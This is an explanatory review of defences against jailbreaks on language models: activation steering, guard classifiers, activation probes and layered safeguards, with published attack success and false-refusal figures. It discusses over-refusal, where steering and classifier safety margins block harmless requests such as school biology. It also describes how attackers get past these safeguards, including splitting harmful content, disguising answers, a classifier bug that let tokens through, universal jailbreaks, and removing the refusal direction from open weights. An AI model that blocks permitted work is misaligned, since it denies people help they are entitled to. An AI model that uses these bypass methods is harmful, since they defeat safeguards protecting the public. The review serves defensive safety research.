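Constant steering adds the same vector to every request's activation, so it makes refusals more common without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two-number example, a = 0.5 moves the harmless activation (4, 0) to (3, 1.5), and the model still answers. But a better-disguised harmful request at (3, 0.4) reaches only 1.9 on the second number, so the model answers that too. If the developer raises a to 0.7, the disguised request reaches 2.5 and the model refuses it, but every harmless request reaches 2.1 and is also refused.

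The same thing happened when Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on every prompt. The model resisted every jailbreak in the test, but it refused 96% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 7.6% without steering. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81% to 65%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 79% to zero.

### Steering only when a condition holds

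One remedy is to check each request before steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with a second vector c, the condition vector, which represents a type of request. Their method, CAST, has four steps:

1. The developer collects activations for harmful and harmless requests and takes the direction along which they differ most as c.
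2. A search program finds the layer and the threshold θ that best separate the two sets.
3. For each new request, the software computes the cosine similarity between the activation h and the part of h that lies along c. This measures how closely h lines up with c, regardless of its length.
4. If the similarity crosses the threshold, the software adds a × v to the activations from then on. Otherwise it changes nothing.

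In the example, let c be (0, 1). The similarity is 0 for the harmless requests, 0.32 for the jailbreak at (3, 1) and 0.13 for the better-disguised one at (3, 0.4). A threshold of 0.2 triggers steering only on the jailbreak at (3, 1), while a threshold of 0.1 triggers it on both. Neither threshold triggers steering on the harmless requests, so their activations stay the same however large a is. Real harmless requests don't all have a similarity of exactly 0, so lowering the threshold eventually triggers steering on some of them.

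Lee and colleagues made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories and as many harmless ones. They tested it on 450 other harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
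| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST therefore gave weakly trained models a similar ability to refuse selectively, though only on undisguised requests.

A developer can also combine conditions into rules. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category, so a health assistant could decline all other topics. This worked best when the category was far in meaning from the other requests.

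CAST depends on its detector, which unfamiliar harmless requests can trigger. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, three models with CAST solved none of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks, apparently because the detector classified the problems as harmful. Zero scores on all three models suggest that the threshold was badly placed or the harmless examples were too narrow. Adding mathematics problems to those examples might fix this case, but a developer would still have to anticipate other harmless requests that could trigger the detector.

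### Leaving harmless activations almost untouched

AlphaSteer avoids an on-off decision. It computes a different steering vector for each activation, and mathematical constraints keep that vector close to zero for harmless requests:

h′ = h + λ × M × P × h

P and M are matrices, and λ sets the strength. The developer builds the matrices as follows:

1. Record the activations of many harmless requests.
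2. Find the directions in which these activations have almost no extent. Real data rarely has directions with exactly none, so the program treats a chosen share of the smallest values as zero.
3. Build P so that it keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. For harmless requests, P × h is then close to zero.
4. Fit M so that M × P × h comes as close as possible to the refusal vector v for a set of harmful requests. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting, and a formula gives the best M directly.

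The harmless activations in the example all lie on the horizontal axis, so P deletes the first number and keeps the second. Both harmful examples become (0, 3), which M must turn into v, so M turns (0, 1) into a third of v. With λ = 1.5, the method adds half of v to the jailbreak at (3, 1), which moves to (2, 2.5), as it did before. The method adds nothing to the harmless requests at any λ, so the developer can raise λ to catch better disguises without causing false refusals.

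Sheng and colleagues tested three models on seven families of jailbreaks built from 100 harmful questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Mean attack success | False refusal, XSTest | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Constant steering | 0.0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 19.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 8.8% | 84% |

AlphaSteer reduced mean attack success from 79.4% to 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 75.3% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-9B, while false refusals rose by less than three percentage points. On Llama, however, 37% of the attacks in one family still succeeded. All the attacks were static, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works on larger models or reasoning models.

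Other groups have used AlphaSteer as a baseline, but they had an interest in showing that their own methods were better. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reran AlphaSteer and found that it balanced safety and usefulness less well than the paper's own method, which sets the steering strength separately for each token. The gap was widest on Qwen2.5-7B, where the original study had reported excellent results. *TERM* (2026) reports a lower rate of false refusals on XSTest for its method than for AlphaSteer, 1.2% against 8.8% on Llama and 5.2% against 20.8% on Gemma. Its AlphaSteer figures match the ones Sheng and colleagues published, so they don't independently confirm the original results.

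### Steering for one purpose can weaken safety elsewhere

Developers also steer models for reasons other than blocking harm, commonly to reduce false refusals by pushing the activations towards compliance. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether a model steered this way still refuses what it should. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples to preserve justified refusals.

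They then measured how often the models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, how often they answered plain harmful requests safely, and how often they did so when one of 25 jailbreaks preceded the request. The jailbreak test had 2,500 cases. The ranges below cover the five methods.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, with jailbreak |
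|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 88–94% | 97% → 87–98% | 55% → 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 88–94% | 88% → 85–93% | 60% → 42–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 84–100% | 95% → 87–96% | 92% → 77–84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72–81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44–50% |

Robustness to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost the most, at 19 to 30 percentage points, or 35% to 55% of its original robustness. A developer who checked only the first two columns would probably still approve most of these methods.

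Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen's activations. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did, so steering meant for harmless requests also moved the jailbroken ones towards compliance. They suggest that tuning the steering on jailbreaks might help but may not generalise to new attacks.

Even vectors that have nothing to do with refusal can have this effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreaks that need only text access. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Qwen2.5-14B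 complied with 4% of plain harmful requests without steering, but with 80% when a jailbreak was combined with steering towards self-awareness.

A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. The angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. For one of the jailbreaks, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from refusal weakened safety, and one that pointed towards it sharply increased false refusals.

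This suggests a simple repair, which is to subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) × r

where v · r measures how much of v lies along r. The repair helped less than the strong correlation would suggest. It reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible: refusal may involve several directions, and later layers may recreate the part that the software removed. In either case, a developer can use the angle as a warning sign but can't rely on the repair to make a vector safe.

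Steering for format carries a similar risk. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for compliance and for output in JSON, a standard data format, both made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A developer therefore has to repeat the jailbreak tests after adding any steering vector.

### Harmful requests with harmless-looking activations

Conditional and constrained steering both fail when a harmful request produces the same activation as harmless ones. In the two-number example, a jailbreak with activation (3, 0) matches harmless requests exactly, so CAST doesn't detect it and AlphaSteer adds nothing to it at any strength.

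*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) states that any defence that decides whether to intervene by comparing one layer's activation with a harmless reference will miss attacks whose activations match that reference. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activations still match.

To measure the problem, the study also compared no defence, constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and steering triggered by a probe. It tested them on seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, using five types of attack. But in November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported. The published success rates therefore cannot show which defence works best or how often real attacks exploit the blind spot.

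The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments, but it is close to true by definition. It doesn't show how hard it is to find a harmful request whose activations look harmless. Goyal and Daumé's analysis of Qwen gives some independent evidence that jailbreaks move activations towards those of harmless requests, although it covers only one layer of one model. AlphaSteer's strong results against seven attack families suggest that many existing jailbreaks don't move them far enough. An attacker would also have to match the harmless reference at every layer where the defence acts, which may be harder than matching it at one.

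Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, found that small perturbations to the activations can make safety-trained models give unsafe answers. Some requests were vulnerable at every layer, and the effects accumulated as the model generated more tokens. Training intended to make the model more robust also changed which layer was most vulnerable. The right layer for steering may therefore change too, so developers should repeat their search for it after each round of training.

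### Who can use steering

Steering requires control of the weights or the serving system, so customers who use a closed model through an API can steer it only if the provider offers that option. Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most accessible and effective alternative for these customers.

For those with access, steering takes little computation. Constant steering adds one vector per token at each chosen layer. AlphaSteer can multiply M and P in advance, which leaves one matrix multiplication per token and layer. With 4,096 numbers per activation, each one takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2% of what a model with 8 billion parameters already does for each token.

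Like the decoding methods, steering cannot protect a model whose weights are public. An attacker who downloads the model can permanently remove the refusal direction from its weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that this takes no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen-7B. For Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and was 79.9% without that prompt.

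## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Unlike steering, a guard classifier doesn't depend on the protected model to refuse, so it can still prevent harm after a jailbreak has worked on the model, as long as the jailbreak doesn't also fool the classifier.

### Before, after or during the answer

An input classifier can block a request before the model uses compute to answer it, but it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain. An output classifier checks the answer itself, so it can catch harmful content even when the request looked harmless. If it needs the complete answer, the user has to wait until the model has finished writing before seeing any of it.

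A streaming classifier removes most of this delay. It scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer once the score is too high, but the user may already have read the part before the stop. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often that part is harmful. They cut off each of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the token where their output classifier would have stopped it. The visible part was already harmful in 117 cases (1.17%).

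The software around a classifier can also fail. In another of their tests, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this bug.

### Choosing the threshold

A classifier gives each text a score, and the software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The table shows invented results for a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

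| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 (20%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| 0.5 | 50 (5%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| 0.3 | 10 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 150 more harmful requests, but blocks about 63 more legitimate requests for each one. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks 999 more legitimate requests for each. Blocking that many legitimate requests might be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent insults. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

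Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. With these weights, one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is as bad as ten more points of missed attacks. This weighting makes sense when attacks are very rare, but a classifier can then score well overall and still miss many of them.

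### Guard models that read a written policy

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan et al., 2023) is a language model that labels both requests and answers. Many later guard models follow the same approach, with a list of harm categories such as weapons or threats, but a fixed list is poorly suited to some applications.

Newer guard models therefore accept rules written by the developer. *OwlSight* (2026) compares four guard models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the whole policy in its system prompt, ShieldGemma takes it as a guideline in a set template, and Llama Guard 4 takes it as a custom category, but Qwen3Guard keeps its own fixed categories. *AdaGuard* (2026) gave Qwen3Guard a policy as additional context, but the model still used its built-in categories, so a guard model that accepts policy text doesn't necessarily apply it. The AdaGuard model writes an analysis and then lists the rules that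 the text breaks. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combines fixed categories with an optional written policy.

Applying an unfamiliar policy is partly a reasoning task. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models that reason before they decide do 3% to 4% better on custom policies than those that don't. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes some guard models, like gpt-oss-safeguard, as producing their reasoning separately from the verdict. Writing out the reasoning delays every request, so *Safety Through Reasoning* suggests turning it on only when the rules are new or have changed. *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in vectors instead of words, and a separate component writes an explanation when someone asks for one.

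Training a classifier on a policy takes longer than putting the policy in a prompt, but the trained classifier may be more accurate and need less computation to run. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model that was prompted with instructions and, in one version, 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and needed less computation.

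### Training data from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers get their name from their constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining household chemicals and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in five steps:

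1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

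This makes the system quick to update, because a new threat requires a new rule and another training run, but nobody has to collect examples by hand. The harmless list is as important as the harmful one, and the classifiers were less robust without it. This is probably because a classifier that cannot recognise harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false refusals down, so it misses more attacks.

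The streaming output classifier has to predict from each unfinished answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let p_t be the classifier's prediction after t tokens. Training minimises

L = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it penalizes confident mistakes the most. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's ability to model language.

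A simple choice for p_t is the current score s_t. But a system that has stopped an answer cannot take that back, so what matters is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, because only one token then affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

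### What the 2025 tests found

The main test with people used a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. On a sample of their prompts, the attack success rate was 14% for the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

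However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer harmless list. Against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

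The evidence of robustness against people and the evidence of few refusals thus came from different systems. In a public demo in February 2025, people again tried to get past the classifiers, this time to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack because participants got feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

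### Judging an answer together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing at Anthropic revealed. Some attacks split harmful content into parts that each look harmless to the input classifier. Others disguise the answer so that it looks harmless to an output classifier that isn't given the request.

Both kinds of attack make the protected model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks. The difference between the two attacked scores matters more than either score, because it suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces the model's capability even less.

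The redesigned system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the answer is generated. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise, and content that was spread out in the request often comes back together in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without training a new one. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier and now had to check answers too, so the system needed 50% more computation than the one it replaced.

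### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

A cascade reduces this cost. A cheap classifier scores every exchange, and only the ones it flags go to a more accurate and expensive classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share q of exchanges reaches the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

In Anthropic's version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second stage alone, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

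The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it refuses nothing. Suppose it flags 98% of attacks and 10% of ordinary exchanges, and the second stage then blocks 95% of the flagged attacks and 0.5% of the flagged ordinary exchanges. Together, the two stages stop 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of attacks and refuse only 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05% of ordinary exchanges. But the second stage never checks the 2% of attacks that the first stage misses, so improving the second stage can't catch them.

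The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second-stage classifier used alone already needed about a third as much computation. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

### Probes: reusing the model's own activations

After these changes, most of the remaining cost was in the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the activations that the protected model computes anyway. Let a_t be the activations at token t, with all layers joined into one long vector. The probe's prediction that the exchange is harmful is

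p_t = σ(z_t), with z_t = w · a_t + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A score for each token creates two problems. One is that an isolated token can score high by chance and stop a harmless answer. Logit smoothing deals with this by averaging the raw scores, or logits, over the last M tokens:

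z̄_t = (z_t + z_t₋₁ + … + z_t₋M₊₁) / M

Cunningham and colleagues averaged raw scores over a window of M = 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a raw score of −3 and one has +6, the +6 token alone gives a predicted probability of harm of 99.8%, while the average of −2.4 gives 8%. Harmful passages usually keep scores high for many tokens, so their average stays high. The running system uses an exponential moving average instead of the window because it requires storing only one number.

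The other problem comes from the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences, after which one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a prediction of 50% on the shared part, although nothing in it is harmful. The softmax-weighted loss gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σ c_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with c_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ)

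The number τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If the smoothed scores at three points are −4, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.06 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for its low scores on the harmless beginning. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty for the one high score is nearly three times as large as before, which is appropriate because a single false alarm would end the answer.

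On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier from the cascade's first stage and nearly matched the larger classifier from its second stage. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. However, the probe flagged more legitimate scientific requests. Averaging its raw score with the larger classifier's worked better than either alone, because the probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks more differently than the two separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

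The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. It then decides using a combined score that weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They report computation relative to the first system.

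| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Found per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

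The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. The drop is 32% from the first system in the table, and the final system has a higher refusal rate than the two before it.

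The evidence on robustness is weaker than the falling rates suggest. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, the expected number of findings in 198,000 queries would be 198,000 × 13 / 695,000 = 3.7. If findings occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of one or none is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

Even if the final system were no better than the first, it would produce this result about one time in eight. Allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate raises that probability to about 15%. The evidence that the final system is better than the cascade is even weaker. At the cascade's rate, the expected number of findings is 1.7, and the probability of one or none is 48%.

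Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favorable to the newer ones would have a probability of about 4%. This is fair evidence that judging an answer together with its request helps, but it doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust, although Anthropic calls the final system "substantially more robust".

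These calculations also don't account for differences between the tests. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the second and third protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with grading criteria. These changes probably made attackers more effective. If so, the figures understate how well the newer systems work. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, because one person can send thousands of near-copies of a failed attack.

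Who does the testing may matter most. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months to develop and used accounts exempt from bans. The paper recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

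The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that it took about five hours to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes to break those against other harmful content.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the request. The main difficulty was length, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and a harmful request may be a short passage in a large codebase. Training on such long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short requests and still work on long ones.

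The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which hides a short harmful passage in a long request. If 100 tokens score +8 and the other 899,900 score −2, the average is −1.999. Using the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely on long requests. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless request of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of a false alarm.

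Their selected probe is a compromise between the two. It computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a learned weight that gives more influence to informative tokens. Anthropic's logit smoothing also averages over a short window, but with equal weights. The table shows the results on four of the test sets.

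| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten by a model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe, highest single scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
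| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The window almost completely solved the length problem. It did little against attacks that another model had rewritten, and the selected probe still missed more than 40% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself did much better on those attacks, but running it on every request costs over 10,000 times as much as running the probe.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe decides cases where its score is very low or very high and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash every time, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything by itself.

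Two independent teams arrived at similar designs, which is good reason to think probes are worth using. It isn't possible to say whose probes are better. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests at 20,000 tokens, so those results are weak evidence of how the probes handle requests fifty times as long. Cyberattacks are also harder to detect, because many legitimate security questions look just like an attacker's. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

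### Wider margins for stronger models

False refusals persist even though classifiers now need less compute, because developers choose stricter thresholds for more capable models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about laboratory results or school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests involving professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

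Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve attackers or defenders, and benign uses. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a deliberate "safety margin", which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The margin seems to affect many more people than the January system's refusals did. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions did not switch to the weaker model, so up to 5% did. January's 0.05% refusal rate was per query. At that rate, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of at least one refusal, assuming refusals were independent.

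It's harder to tell how much the wider margin has improved safety. SC Media reports that a public reward programme for Fable 5, with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for specific tasks. But if people find a weakness once in 198,000 queries, as in the January test, a test of 100,000 queries would miss it about 60% of the time.

Anthropic also keeps changing the classifiers after release. When someone reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it. In September 2026, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

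## Whether several safeguards fail together

None of the methods described so far stops every attack, so developers combine them. If one safeguard fails, another may still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on how independent the safeguards' failures are. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail in the same cases.

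### How correlation changes the result

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that each layer misses. The share that both miss is

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, the square root is 0.12, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the probability that both layers fail.

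| Correlation r | Attacks that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with these rates, every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds no protection.

Layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common, because some harmful requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose each of two layers misses 2% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, and their mistakes on any given request are independent. If a fifth of requests are hard, each layer misses 13.6% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that 1.8% of requests get past both layers, but the true figure is 7.2%. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets 36% of them through.

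### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these correlations in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, first posted in August 2026. They protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, with seven safeguards: a filter for improbable text, a test for unusual tokens, two probes at different layers, a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, and a voting method like SmoothLLM's. They ran attacks aimed at 100 harmful goals three times, using different random seeds.

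They distinguish three quantities:

- The goals an attacker can reach through each safeguard. The researchers attack each safeguard separately and compare the goals reached. The same goal may require a different prompt for each safeguard.
- The prompts that pass each safeguard. The researchers send identical prompts to all of them. The formula above describes this case, because in a real system every layer handles the same request.
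- Success against the assembled system. The attacker searches for prompts that get past all the layers at once.

Developers cannot use a study that measures only the goals to determine how often one prompt will defeat two layers. Even results for shared prompts don't show what an attacker will find by searching for prompts that defeat the whole system.

### Running the same attack twice

The main attack was an automated search that tried a median of 720 prompts per goal and adapted to each safeguard. Although the search is partly random, some goals are easier than others, so its successes against two safeguards will be correlated even if the safeguards do nothing. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against unprotected Vicuna. The correlations between runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62. This test can detect a weakness shared by two safeguards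 only if their correlation is clearly higher than this baseline.

None of the pairs passed that test. Correlations among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest, between the two probes, was only 0.026 above the control's average, while the control's three values differed by up to 0.094. A correlation of 0.6 is high, so the safeguards don't appear independent, but the experiment can't attribute the correlation to any particular pairing. Most of the correlation came from differences in how easily the attack reached each goal. Adjusting for these differences, as measured on the unprotected model, reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

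Without safeguards, the search reached only about 15 of the 100 goals on Llama-2, too few for a stable control. The three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, it had seemed clear that no pair exceeded the control, but that result did not hold after the third.

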